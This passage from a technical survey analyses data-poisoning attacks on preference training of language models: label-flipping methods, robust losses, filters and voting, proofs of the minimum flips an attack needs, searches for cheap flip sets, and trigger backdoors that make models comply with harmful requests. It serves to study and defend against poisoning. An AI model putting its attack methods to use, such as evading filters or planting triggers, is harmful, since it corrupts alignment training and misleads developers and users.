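where k is the number of parameters and n the number of pairs. The bound also requires the reference policy to produce sufficiently varied answers. Reaching the same guarantee as with clean labels takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs, or about 1.6 times as many at an error rate of 10%, 6 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%.

They trained GPT-2 large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A separate sentiment model supplied the true labels, 40% of which they flipped at random. DPO scored 0.99 with clean labels. With the flipped labels, DPO ended at 0.88, cDPO at 0.83 and rDPO at 0.99. A version of the method for reward models raised PPO's score from 0.78 to 0.94. On HH-RLHF with no added flips and ε set to 0.1, rDPO improved Llama 2 7B's win rate by 51%, compared with 46% for DPO.

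### An attacker's flips do not average out

The first equation in the derivation does not hold when an attacker chooses which labels to flip. It gives every label the same chance of being wrong, but an attacker can flip most of the labels on one question and none elsewhere.

Recall the ten comparisons between answers A and B, nine of which favoured A until an attacker flipped five. If a share s of the recorded labels favours A, the corrected loss is lowest when

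σ(d) = (s − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

After the attack, s is 0.4, so the ordinary loss gives A a 40% chance of being preferred. If the developer sets ε to the true poisoning rate of 0.05%, the correction changes almost nothing. If the developer also allows for honest errors and sets ε to 0.2, A's chance falls to 33% and the gap widens from −0.41 to −0.69. The correction amplifies whichever side has the majority, which here is the attacker's, so no value of ε below one half can make A the preferred response again.

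Tuning ε does not solve this. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing it by cross-validation, but when an attack changes only 0.3% of the labels, the result mostly reflects accidental labeling errors.

### Offsets for individual labels

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, drop the assumption of a single error rate. Their method, R3M, gives each pair i its own offset δᵢ and models the chance of its recorded label as σ(dᵢ + δᵢ), where dᵢ is the score of the recorded winner minus that of the loser. A positive offset explains away a label that the scores make improbable. Each offset adds a penalty of λ|δᵢ| to the loss, so most offsets stay at zero. For given scores, the best offset is

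δᵢ = max(ln(1/λ − 1) − dᵢ, 0)

With λ = 0.6, a label that contradicts a gap of 2.20 gets an offset of 1.79, and its push on the gap drops from 0.9 to 0.6. No label's push can exceed λ. Labels that already fit the scores keep their ordinary influence.

On Llama 2 7B, R3M did better than DPO both with the original HH-RLHF labels and with 10% and 20% of them flipped at random. With the original labels, R3M won 64.1% of comparisons against the starting model, and DPO won 59.9%. R3M gave offsets to only 1.2% of those labels, far fewer than the 39% estimated to be wrong.

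Bukharin and colleagues also ran a test closer to an attack, flipping the labels on the pairs with the largest true difference in reward in three simulated robot tasks. The table gives the robot's return as a share of the return from training on the true reward.

| Labels flipped | HalfCheetah, ordinary loss | HalfCheetah, R3M | Ant, ordinary loss | Ant, R3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 94% | 90% | 88% | 92% |
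| 12.5% | 84% | 87% | 75% | 82% |
| 25% | 9% | 21% | 21% | 26% |

The third robot, Hopper, did badly at every rate. At 25%, R3M recovers only a small part of the loss.

Their theorem does cover deliberately chosen errors. It bounds the squared error in the rewards by an amount proportional to (s + k)/n, where s is now the number of wrong labels and k the number of prompt–answer combinations. But the theorem averages the error over all comparisons in the dataset, so a large error on a rare question adds little to the average. The attack on A and B moves their gap by 2.60, which adds less than 0.01. The proof also sets the penalty so high that every offset is zero, so the bound applies equally to ordinary training and gives no evidence that the offsets help.

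The offsets could do harm in the attack on A and B. Once six of the ten labels favour B, the four that still favour A disagree with the scores. With λ just below 0.6, the offsets would reduce the influence of those four honest labels but not of the five flipped ones.

### Predicting which labels are wrong

Xu and colleagues estimate a separate flip probability for each pair from features that might confuse an annotator: the length of the answers, how improbable the model finds their wording, and how close their scores are. If p is the model's probability for the recorded label and ε is now that pair's flip probability, flipping-aware DPO minimises

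−log[(1 − ε)·p + ε·(1 − p)]

Training alternates between the language model and a small logistic regression that predicts ε. When ε exceeds one half, the training update from that label reverses direction, which in effect flips the label back.

In their tests, flips depended on such features instead of occurring evenly. The table gives accuracy on clean test pairs from UltraFeedback.

| Method | Pythia 1B, 20% | Pythia 1B, 40% | Llama 3.1 8B, 20% | Llama 3.1 8B, 40% | Mistral 7B, 20% | Mistral 7B, 40% |
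|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.6% | 51.9% | 73.9% | 65.0% | 71.4% | 62.1% |
| cDPO | 59.0% | 53.9% | 75.2% | 65.7% | 73.0% | 63.2% |
| rDPO | 61.7% | 47.7% | 74.0% | 64.0% | 72.0% | 63.1% |
| Flipping-aware DPO | 69.8% | 70.8% | 78.8% | 78.9% | 78.1% | 78.5% |

rDPO matched clean training on the film-review task with 40% of the labels flipped at random. In this experiment, with 40% flipped according to a pattern, it was one point better than plain DPO on Mistral, one point worse on Llama and four points worse on Pythia. This is the clearest experimental sign that the corrected loss depends on the flips being random, although the tasks also differ.

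The test suits flipping-aware DPO unusually well. Xu and colleagues generated the flips with a logistic regression on the same kinds of features that their method uses, then gave the method only the length features to make its task harder. Length alone was nearly enough, since the predicted flip probabilities had a correlation of 0.94 with the true ones. Accuracy also makes the harm to the model's writing look larger than it is. On Pythia, DPO's win rate against the starting model fell only from 67.0% to 64.4% with 40% of the labels flipped.

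Xu and colleagues prove that their loss leads to the same result as clean data if the flip probabilities are correct, but an attacker can make those probabilities impossible to estimate correctly from the labels alone. The formula gives the same value if p is replaced by 1 − p and ε by 1 − ε, so a topic on which an attacker has flipped most labels produces the same data as one on which annotators honestly hold the opposite view. The method resolves this ambiguity by relying on what the language model learns early in training, which again favours the majority.

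It might still help against RankPoison, whose 16,500 flips follow a rule based on length and score. Ninety flips among 30,000 pairs probably leave too faint a pattern to learn. No one seems to have tested either case. *RE-PO*, presented at ICLR in 2026, cites adversarial feedback as part of its motivation. However, Yang and colleagues concluded in October 2026 that robust methods for fixed preference datasets had so far addressed random noise and shifts in the data, but not attacks with a specific target.

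### Filters and ALIBI against deliberate flips

Wu and colleagues tried three kinds of defence against their 90-flip attacks on LLaMA-7B:

- A loss filter trains a reward model, removes the pairs with the highest loss and trains again. They removed one and a half times as many pairs as the attacker had flipped, which assumes that the developer knows the size of the attack.
- A spectral filter joins the representations of the winning and losing answers in each pair and removes pairs that look statistically unusual.
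- ALIBI, a method from research on privacy, adds random noise to the labels to limit how much training can depend on any one of them, then uses Bayes' rule to estimate the original labels.

None made much difference, and ALIBI was completely ineffective. As with the attack itself, this was a single run.

ALIBI did better on the Amazon reviews. With 10% of the labels flipped, it cut the success rate of promotion attacks from 100% to about 60% and that of demotion attacks to about 40%. It also helped with the Hopper and Walker2D robots, but not with Reacher. In the video games, the loss filter was usually about as good as ALIBI, and the spectral filter was generally ineffective. The attacks remained fairly successful even where a defence helped.

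Wang and colleagues tested a loss filter against RankPoison by removing the 5% of pairs with the highest loss. Mean answer length fell from 85.6 to 76.8 tokens, which undid about two fifths of the attack's effect. Harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 12.0%, although the reward model became slightly better at recognising the safer answer. The filter may have removed unpoisoned pairs that helped the model learn difficult safety cases.

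The filter does poorly mainly because RankPoison flips only pairs with small score gaps. With a gap of 0.2, the loss is 0.60 for an honest label and 0.80 for a flipped one. An honest but unusual label on a pair with a gap of 2.20 has a loss of 2.30, so the filter removes it before the flipped label.

The flips against LLaMA-7B included clear-cut pairs and all pushed similar answers in the same direction. The attack succeeded because the reward model learned from them. Once the model has learned a flipped label, its loss on that label is low, even if the pair is clear-cut and one might expect a high loss. A loss filter therefore works worst on an attack that has already succeeded, and best on scattered errors that the model has failed to fit.

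Spectral filters face a different obstacle, because a flipped label may not make an example look unusual. Flipping only swaps the positions of two ordinary answers and leaves their text unchanged.

A human reviewer can mistake a flipped label for an honest minority opinion. If 16% of honest labels in a dataset of 30,000 go against the majority view, about 4,900 honest labels do so. A reviewer who could find every label that goes against the majority would still have to examine about 55 for each of the attacker's 90.

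Removing them all would also discard honest minority opinions, with unpredictable effects on quality. When Bukharin and colleagues applied a filter to data with no added flips, DPO's win rate rose from 57.7% to 62.6% on summaries but fell from 59.9% to 55.1% on dialogue.

### Majority voting

Wu and colleagues recommend collecting many labels for each pair and taking the majority. For independent errors, this works well. If each annotator is wrong with probability e, the majority of three is wrong with probability

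3e²(1 − e) + e³

The InstructGPT agreement figure implies an error rate of 16.4%. A majority vote lowers this to 7.2% with three annotators and 3.4% with five. Real gains are probably smaller, because several annotators may misjudge the same confusing pair.

Colluding annotators do not make independent errors. Suppose four of 70 annotators collude by always voting for the wrong answer, and the platform assigns response pairs to annotators at random. The table gives the share of pairs that end up with the wrong label.

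| Honest error rate | Labels per pair | Wrong without collusion | Wrong with collusion | Added by the colluders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0% | 5.7% | 5.7 points |
| 0% | 3 | 0% | 0.7% | 0.7 points |
| 16.4% | 1 | 16.4% | 21.2% | 4.8 points |
| 16.4% | 3 | 7.2% | 11.4% | 4.3 points |

If honest annotators never erred, colluders would need two of the three votes, which they would rarely get. With realistic error rates, a single colluder wins whenever at least one of the two honest annotators is wrong, which happens 30% of the time. Voting then removes more than half of the honest errors but only about a tenth of the damage that colluders add. When two responses are so close that honest annotators are equally likely to choose either, a single colluder gets the desired result 75% of the time.

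Collecting more votes per pair would help, but labeling costs would rise proportionally. Assigning pairs to annotators at random would also help, because colluders who can choose their tasks could all vote on the pairs they want to flip. Voting doesn't protect against someone who changes the dataset after the votes have been combined into a single label.

### Newer ways to find flipped labels

Wenbin Wu tested whether statistical methods could detect random label flips that don't show up in accuracy. Comparing several reward models, trained from different random starts, with models trained on clean labels detected a flip rate of 10%. A test on a single model reliably detected 20%. Both methods need a reference known to be clean, or several extra training runs, and they show that a dataset has a problem without identifying which labels were flipped. The lowest rate tested was more than 30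 times the 0.3% that was enough for an attack on LLaMA-7B.

Earlier methods mostly filtered data with rules of thumb or by comparing several models. *SAFER* (2025) instead examines the reward model's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates this activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The features related to safety help identify the preference pairs that most influence it. This could make human review more efficient, but an attacker could use the same information to choose which labels to flip.

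Reliability-weighted DPO, from October 2026, tries to concentrate its corrections on flipped labels. With 10% to 30% of the labels flipped, its model won 53% to 55% of comparisons against a model trained with DPO on clean labels. PLC-DPO, the strongest earlier method, did about as well, even though its corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than chance. A method can therefore withstand random flips without identifying them. The win rates above 50% also suggest that part of the benefit is unrelated to the added flips.

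Developers could ask a language model to relabel the data and look for disagreements. This partly worked for R3M, since Claude 3 agreed less often with the labels that R3M had given offsets. But a model that sees the recorded label before judging the pair might accept an attacker's flip, so a safer check would hide the label until the model has chosen. Wenbin Wu had 15 language models choose between two answers, then told them that the other answer was much better and asked them to reconsider. Among the 13 models tested without a procedural fault, the median one switched in 91% of cases.

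## How many flips an attack needs in theory

An experiment can show that 90 flips were enough for an attack, but not that 50 would have failed. Establishing the minimum requires a proof, and so far the proofs cover only simplified models. Yang and colleagues (ICML 2026) and Kusaka and colleagues (AAAI 2026) both assume that each answer has fixed features, then ask how few labels an attacker must change to make training produce the model the attacker wants.

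### Why a flip has the same effect throughout training

In a log-linear policy, the log-probability of an answer is a weighted sum of its features, ψ·θ, minus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. This term cancels when one subtracts the log-probabilities of the two answers in a pair. What remains depends only on the feature difference Δψ, here the winner's features minus the loser's. The DPO gradient for one pair is therefore

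gradient with the honest label = −β · σ(−s) · Δψ, where s = β · Δψ · (θ − θ₀)

Flipping the label reverses the sign of both s and Δψ:

gradient with the flipped label = β · σ(s) · Δψ

Subtracting the first from the second gives the effect of the flip:

shift = β · Δψ · [σ(s) + σ(−s)] = β · Δψ

The last step uses the identity σ(s) + σ(−s) = 1. The result does not depend on the parameters θ, so a flip changes the gradient by the same vector throughout training. An attacker who knows the features can compute this change for every pair in advance, without training a model or inverting a Hessian as in the gradient attacks on reward models.

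### Flips that must add up to a target

Suppose the attacker wants training to end at parameters θ†. Yang and colleagues add a penalty of (λ/2)·‖θ − θ₀‖² to the DPO loss. This makes the loss strongly convex, so it has a single minimum, the only point where the gradient is zero. Let g be the gradient of the clean loss at θ†. It measures how strongly the honest labels and the penalty pull training away from the target. The attack succeeds exactly when the flips cancel that pull:

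sum of β · Δψ over the flipped pairs = −g

The attacker has a list of fixed vectors, one per pair, and must find the smallest subset that adds up to a given vector. The sum need not be exact, because if it is within ε of that vector, training ends within ε/m of θ†, where m measures how strongly the loss curves.

Deciding whether a suitable subset exists is NP-hard in general, which means no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. With a single feature, each shift is a number, and the attacker faces the subset-sum problem of finding numbers on a list that add up to a given total. This hardness gives little protection because it concerns the worst cases. An attacker only needs to come close in one case, which is usually easy with one feature and many pairs.

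An exact solution may also not exist. Fifty pairs have 2⁵⁰ subsets, about a million billion, and flipping the labels in each subset reaches one point. A target chosen without regard to those points will almost certainly not be one of them.

### A minimum number of flips

Yang and colleagues assume that each answer's feature vector has a length of at most 1. A feature difference then has a length of at most 2, and a single flip shifts the gradient by at most 2β. Since the shifts have to cancel g,

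number of flips ≥ ‖g‖ / (2β)

If ‖g‖ is 50 and β is 0.1, each flip contributes at most 0.2, so the attack needs at least 250 flips. If the attacker can accept missing the target by 10, the attack needs at least 200.

The attacker could succeed with 250 flips only if the two answers in every pair had exactly opposite features and every shift pointed along −g. If the feature differences have a length of 0.5 instead of 2, the same target takes at least 1,000 flips. If each shift also points 60 degrees away from −g, only half of its length counts, and the minimum rises to 2,000.

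The bound is exact in the worked example with 10,000 comparisons between polite and rude answers. Suppose polite answers have a single feature of +1 and rude ones −1, so that every feature difference has a length of 2, and the attacker wants the trained model to be no politer than the reference policy. At the reference policy s is zero, so each label has a pull of ½ · β · 2 = β. The 7,000 labels for politeness and the 3,000 for rudeness leave a net pull of 4,000β. Each flip reduces the net pull by 2β, so the attacker needs 2,000 flips, which is also the number that produces a tie.

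### Does a small β protect the model?

In experiments by Pathmanathan and colleagues, trigger attacks did more harm when β was lower, even though the formula ‖g‖/(2β) on its own suggests that a developer could make attacks require more flips by lowering β. Yang and colleagues point out that smaller values of β weaken each flip, so cancelling a fixed g may take more of them.

The two findings are compatible because g is not fixed. The gradient of every honest pair contains the factor β as well, so g shrinks along with the shifts. In the politeness example, β cancels completely. For other targets, writing out g gives

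minimum = ½ · ‖ sum of σ(−s) · Δψ − (λ/β) · (θ† − θ₀) ‖

where the sum covers all pairs and s takes its value at the target. β now appears in two places, and its effects can work in opposite directions.

One effect is through s. Suppose the attacker wants to multiply the odds of a rude answer under the reference policy by nine. A score gap of d multiplies the odds by e^(d/β), so the gap has to be β · ln 9. Without the penalty, the minimum is as follows.

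| β | Score gap needed | Labels that must favour rudeness | ‖g‖ | Minimum flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.20 | 90% | 12,000 | 6,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 55.5% | 509 | 2,548 |

Lowering β by a factor of 10 lowers ‖g‖ by a factor of 24, so the attack becomes cheaper.

The other effect comes from the penalty, which makes up more of the sum as β falls. If λ is large, a low β does protect the model. But the standard DPO loss has no penalty of this kind, so the first effect matters more in practice. The bound alone does not determine how β affects an attack.

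### When no set of K flips can succeed

The simple bound lets all the shifts point the same way. In real data they point in different directions and partly cancel or miss each other. Yang and colleagues use this to prove that no attack with K flips can succeed if

(‖g‖ − ε)² > B² · [K + μ · K · (K − 1)]

B is the length of the longest shift. The *coherence* μ measures how closely the two most similar shifts in the dataset line up, from 0 for perpendicular shifts to 1 for parallel or opposite ones. K shifts can add up to a length of K·B if they are parallel, but only √K·B if they are perpendicular. The table gives the fewest flips this condition allows when ‖g‖ is 50, B is 0.2 and ε is zero.

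| Coherence μ | Fewest flips |
|---|---|
| 1 | 250 |
| 0.807 | 279 |
| 0.263 | 487 |
| 0 | 62,500 |

The two middle values come from real data. Yang and colleagues measured 0.807 in a random subset of 401 pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset and 0.263 in a subset of the same size selected for variety. In a large dataset, two nearly identical comparisons are enough to bring μ close to 1, and the condition then hardly improves on the simple bound.

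A second condition is less sensitive to a few duplicates:

‖g‖ − ε > √K · ‖V‖

V is the matrix whose columns are all the shifts, and ‖V‖ is its spectral norm, the most it can stretch a vector of length one. This norm is large when many pairs in the dataset have shifts along the same direction.

Each condition rules out only one target policy, so an attacker who would accept any of several harmful policies can pick the one with the smallest g. The conditions can show that an attack is impossible but not that one is possible, so a dataset that fails both may still be safe.

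A developer never sees the clean labels, but can use the conditions to identify policies those labels could not have produced. If someone flipped K labels, flipping the same K back restores the clean data. So if the conditions, computed on the labels received, show that K flips cannot produce a policy, the clean labels could not have produced it either.

### Searching for the right flips

Yang and colleagues propose two ways to find the flips. The first temporarily lets the attacker flip a pair any whole number of times. The possible sums then form a lattice, a regular grid in many dimensions, and mathematicians have long had approximate methods for finding a grid point near a target. The search minimises

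‖V·z + g‖² + M² · ‖z‖²

where z lists how many times the attacker flips each pair. The second term discourages meaningless solutions, since flipping a pair twice costs four times as much as flipping it once. An algorithm called LLL finds a more convenient description of the grid, and Babai's nearest-plane algorithm then rounds the target to a nearby grid point.

M is hard to choose. If it is too small, nothing prevents repeated flips, and if it is too large, the optimal solution flips too few labels or none. Yang and colleagues prove that repeated flips disappear when M is above one threshold, and that the objective favours the smallest successful attack when M is below another. These thresholds were 1.69 and 0.68 on artificial data and 6.72 and 1.32 on the Stanford data, so no value of M satisfied both guarantees, although small values worked well in practice. The worst-case guarantee for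 the rounding step is also very weak. With 50 pairs, the result could be about 237 million times as far from the target as the best grid point.

The second search is greedy and suits an attacker with a fixed budget. It picks the pair whose shift lines up best with −g, subtracts that shift, and repeats with the remainder. It provably finds the right flips if the shifts are different enough from one another. For K flips with shifts of equal length, μ has to be below 1/(2K − 1), or about 0.053 for ten flips. Because the search ignores the sign when it compares a shift with the remainder, it can pick one that points the wrong way and makes the remainder longer.

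Yang and colleagues tested both searches on planted attacks. They picked some pairs at random, added up their shifts and used the sum as the target, so a perfect solution always existed. On the Stanford data, they hid 7 flips among 50 pairs for the lattice search and 10 among 401 for the greedy search. In a direct comparison on 50 pairs, both searches found all 7 flips, the lattice search in 0.69 seconds and the greedy search in 0.00014 seconds. With 401 pairs, the greedy search did clearly better on the varied subset than on the random one, where it made more wrong picks.

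These results show that the searches can find a solution when one exists, but not that an attacker could reach a policy chosen for the harm it does. The tests are also easier than the NP-hardness result suggests. Each answer had 768 features, taken from the small language model DistilBERT, so there were more features than pairs. The shifts are then normally linearly independent, so V·x = −g has at most one solution, even if x may contain fractions, and ordinary linear algebra would find it. The search becomes hard when pairs outnumber features, as they do in most real preference datasets.

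The features in this test were also longer than the theory assumes. With β at 1, the longest shift was 3.47, above the theory's maximum of 2, so the minimum number of flips in this test would be ‖g‖/3.47.

### Replacing an attack with a cheaper one

Kusaka and colleagues take an existing attack and ask whether fewer flips would produce the same reward model. Let pᵢ be the probability that the label on pair i favours the first answer, and let Δψᵢ be the first answer's features minus the second's. A linear reward model with weights r has finished training when

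sum of [pᵢ − σ(r·Δψᵢ)] · Δψᵢ = 0

The labels affect this condition only through the sum of pᵢ·Δψᵢ, so any two sets of labels with the same sum train the same reward model.

Suppose three pairs have feature differences of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and all three labels favour the first answer. An attacker who flips the first two labels changes the sum by (1, 1). Flipping only the third has the same effect, so one flip can replace two.

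To find all such savings at once, let aᵢ be the change that the original attack makes to pᵢ, and cᵢ the change in the cheaper version. The attacker has to

minimise the sum of |cᵢ|, subject to sum of cᵢ·Δψᵢ = sum of aᵢ·Δψᵢ and 0 ≤ pᵢ + cᵢ ≤ 1

This is a convex programme, and with this measure of how much the attacker changes, it is also a linear one, which standard software can solve efficiently. It is easier than the NP-hard problem because it allows fractional changes to labels. A change of 0.3 makes sense if ten people label each pair and the attacker can change three of the labels, but not if each pair has only one label.

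The programme has one equation for each feature and one unknown for each pair. With 3,072 features and 160,800 pairs, the attacker can vary the labels in more than 157,000 independent ways without affecting the reward model. This is why an attack needs few flips when there are many pairs and few features. Kusaka and colleagues prove that adding features to a fixed set of pairs never lowers the minimum number of flips.

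They also give a lower and an upper bound on that cost. Both split the original attack's changes into a part that affects the reward model and a part that has no effect. If u is the part with an effect, then

minimum cost ≥ (sum of uᵢ²) / (largest |uᵢ|)

The upper bound comes from mixing u with the original attack, using weights that keep every probability between 0 and 1. When each pair has a single label, the original attack normally gets all the weight. The upper bound then shows only that the version meant to use fewer flips needs no more than the original, which was already clear.

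On artificial data, the programme began to reduce the number of flips once there were about five times as many pairs as features. The minimum number of flips lay between the lower bound and the sum of |uᵢ|, which was three to four times the lower bound.

### The savings on real language models

Kusaka and colleagues applied the programme to RankPoison, the attack that lengthens answers by flipping 5% of the labels. For each model, they solved the programme using the model's features before training, rounded the result to whole labels, and trained the model with DPO.

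| Data and model | Pairs per feature | Flips saved | Length increase, RankPoison | Length increase, fewer flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 52 | 30.4% | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7B | 39 | 29.8% | 1.08 | 0.87 |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13B | 31 | 20.0% | 1.63 | 1.27 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 24 | 13.4% | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7B | 18 | 10.6% | 0.29 | 0.29 |
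| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13B | 14 | 8.2% | 0.25 | 0.37 |

The savings rise steadily with the number of pairs per feature, as the theory predicts. On a third dataset, which had slightly fewer training pairs than Phi-3.5-mini has features, the method saved nothing.

The length increases fit the theory less well. The theory predicts that the last two columns match, but for Phi-3.5-mini on HH-RLHF, using 30% fewer flips halved the increase. For Llama-2-13B on PKU-SafeRLHF, the attack with fewer flips lengthened answers more. Both differences are much larger than the standard errors, which are 0.02 or less in these runs. The declines for the two Llama models on HH-RLHF could be due to chance.

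Rounding may explain some of the loss. An optimal solution to a linear programme like this can leave as many labels fractional as there are features. For Phi-3.5-mini, that is up to 3,072 labels, more than half of the roughly 5,600 flips that remained. But rounding should have mattered more on PKU-SafeRLHF, where the attack involves fewer flips, and the same model lost little of the effect there. Kusaka and colleagues did not compare their method with leaving out 30% of RankPoison's flips, so it is unclear how much the programme helped in the HH-RLHF run.

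### Assumptions behind the minimum

The proofs of the minimum number of flips depend on conditions that real training does not meet, as Kusaka and colleagues acknowledge. They assume that the features stay fixed, while DPO normally changes the whole network. They also assume that training finds the exact minimum of the expected loss, with no early stopping and no chance variation from a finite dataset. Finally, they assume that the attacker knows which features the reward model uses and can set each label to any fraction.

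Without the first assumption, an attack could need far fewer flips. If training can change the features, the attacker's thousands of equations reduce to one in the worst case. The attacker could satisfy it by flipping the pairs with the widest score gaps under the target reward, in the direction the attack requires, until the total is right. Kusaka and colleagues consider this case too pessimistic. It requires the network to learn features that distinguish answers only by the attacker's reward, and training might reach another solution that fits the labels equally well.

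For a neural network trained with DPO, Yang and colleagues show that a flip still shifts the gradient by an exact amount:

shift = β · [∇log π(chosen) − ∇log π(rejected)]

But this vector now changes as the network trains. An attacker can compute the shifts at the target parameters, which takes a separate gradient calculation for each pair, and choose flips that cancel g there. Training would then stay at the target if it got there, but it might never get there. The minimum of ‖g‖/(2β) is also no longer guaranteed, because these gradients can be longer than 2.

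### Injected pairs and the size of the dataset

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, study the same kind of target, but their attacker adds new pairs instead of flipping labels. For DPO with N existing pairs, they prove that the attacker can succeed by adding a number of pairs proportional to βN + λ, with further factors that depend on how far the target is from the clean and reference policies. Doubling a large dataset therefore roughly doubles this bound.

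Yang and colleagues describe this as showing that the attacker *needs* a number of pairs that grows linearly with the dataset. The theorem only shows that such a number is sufficient. The corresponding lower bound, apart from rounding, is

injected pairs ≥ λ · (‖θ† − θ₀‖ − √ε)² / 0.28 − N

Here ε is the allowed squared distance from the target parameters. A single pair can contribute at most 0.28 towards the target, however the attacker designs it. The formula subtracts N because the existing pairs might all favour the target already. With λ at 1, a distance of 10 and a negligible ε, the formula gives a useful minimum only for datasets of fewer than about 360 pairs. Nika and colleagues point out that the bound can become vacuous in this way.

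If features have length at most 1, each new pair contributes less than 2β to the gradient at the target, so an exact attack needs more than ‖g‖/(2β) injected pairs. If a dataset grows by adding more pairs of the same kind, and those pairs oppose the target on balance, g and the minimum number of injected pairs grow in proportion. In the politeness example, an attacker needs 4,000 new pairs to produce a tie, and would need 40,000 if the dataset had 100,000 comparisons in the same proportions.

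Nika and colleagues' attack would be hard to carry out with text. It assumes that the attacker can write an answer whose features differ from another answer's by any chosen vector. It also consists of copies of a single comparison, so a simple check for duplicates would find it.

Their comparison of training methods favours DPO. As the target moves further away, DPO tends to stay closer to the reference policy under attack than RLHF does. Pathmanathan and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, but mainly from trigger attacks on neural networks, so the two results do not contradict each other.

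### When the count matters more than the share

Experiments with triggers suggest that the number of poisoned examples an attack needs may hardly depend on the size of the dataset. For the largest study of this question, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on 6 to 260 billion tokens. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase came before random text. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

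Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. The added examples were harmless instructions, while the number of refusals to harmful requests always equalled the number of poisoned examples. The data that could have counteracted the attack therefore did not grow with the rest, which helps explain the result.

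These experiments added whole documents and example answers rather than preference labels, but the theory of g suggests why their result differs from Nika and colleagues'. A fixed target policy specifies the probability of every answer to every prompt. If it contradicts what a model learns from honest labels about ordinary prompts, each additional honest pair makes g longer.

A triggered behaviour can leave answers to ordinary prompts unchanged. Suppose a log-linear policy has a feature that is present only in harmful answers to prompts with the trigger. This feature is zero in every honest pair, so honest pairs contribute nothing to the corresponding component of g, and only the penalty λ counteracts the attack there. If the target policy otherwise matches the clean policy, the other components of g are zero, and the number of poisoned pairs required does not depend on the size of the dataset.

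The same reasoning applies to some attacks without a trigger, such as reversing answers A and B in the worked example, as long as the added pairs involve no similar answers. But an attacker who can only flip labels has to find a target that few honest labels oppose, while an attacker who can edit prompts can create such a target.

Two theoretical papers on classifiers support this account. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) analyses models that are linear in their inputs and finds that a trigger works best along directions in which the clean data vary little. A rare word is one such trigger. Strengthening the trigger in the training data makes the attack more successful up to a point, then less successful.

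*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) compares a model with fixed features to one that learns its own, using a single artificial neuron. The attacker needs a stronger trigger when a smaller share of the data is poisoned. If that share falls by a factor of 10,000, the trigger has to be 100 times as strong with fixed features but only 10 times as strong with learned ones, because the neuron learns to detect the trigger. Calculations based on fixed features would therefore underestimate an attacker, especially at low poisoning rates. The result covers only one neuron and artificial data, but it is consistent with the worst case in which training can change a reward model's features.

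No one seems to have run the equivalent test on preference data, which would hold the number of poisoned pairs constant while adding honest ones. Souly and colleagues note that earlier studies of poisoning after pretraining, including those on preference data, did not vary the mixture this way and often reported only the poisoning rate.

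## What robust training methods guarantee in theory

A theorem on the minimum number of flips shows which attacks are impossible. Robust training methods are meant to limit the damage when an attacker has enough flips to change the model. A guarantee for such a method bounds the damage whichever K labels the attacker flips. Depending on the guarantee, the damage is measured as the trained policy's distance from the clean model or as the *suboptimality gap*, the average reward that the trained policy loses compared with the best policy.

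A proof can bound the damage from every attack. Experiments cannot, because a defence that withstands every tested attack may fail against a new one. But the bound can be far larger than the damage any known attack does, and the proofs assume a linear reward model or a log-linear policy with fixed features.

### Coverage and the share of flipped labels

How much damage a given share of flips can do depends on how the honest labels are spread over questions. In the worked example, comparisons between answers A and B made up 0.001 of the dataset, and the five flips made up 0.0005. The attacker can therefore flip 0.0005/0.001, or half, of the labels on that question.

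The strongest guarantees depend on a general version of this ratio, α/ξ. α is the share of pairs the attacker corrupts, and ξ measures *coverage*, or how much the feature differences vary in the direction where they vary least. If every question had its own direction and every feature difference had length 1, ξ would be the share of pairs on the rarest question. The data have *uniform coverage* if ξ is above zero.

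Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, proved what they believe are the first guarantees of this kind for RLHF on a fixed dataset. Their attacker can change the features of the answers as well as the labels. Under uniform coverage, the method fits the reward model in rounds until the fit hardly improves. Each round keeps the fraction 1 − α of pairs whose labels are most probable under the current model, then refits the model on those pairs. A reinforcement learning algorithm that tolerates corrupted data then trains the policy on the resulting rewards.

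Each round is a loss filter, and a loss filter did little against the 90 labels that Wu and colleagues flipped in LLaMA-7B's training data. This does not contradict the theorem, which applies only if α, the fraction of corrupted pairs, is at most ξ/5. When feature vectors have length at most 1, ξ cannot exceed 4 divided by the number of features. The theorem therefore covers at most 0.2% corrupted pairs with 384 features, and at most 0.02% with the 4,096 features of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. Both limits are below the 0.3% that Wu and colleagues flipped.

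In *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025) obtained better rates when the attacker can only change labels. The table gives the part of the suboptimality gap that depends on α, without constants.

| What the data must cover | Mandal and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Every direction in feature space | slightly worse than α | α |
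| The directions that distinguish the target policy | α^(1/4) | √α |
| The same, with a further condition on the target policy's average features | √α | – |

These rates differ widely at low α. When 0.3% of labels are flipped, √α is 0.055 and α^(1/4) is 0.23. To halve the gap, a developer would have to cut the share of flipped labels to a half of its original value under the first rate, a quarter under the second, and a sixteenth under the third.

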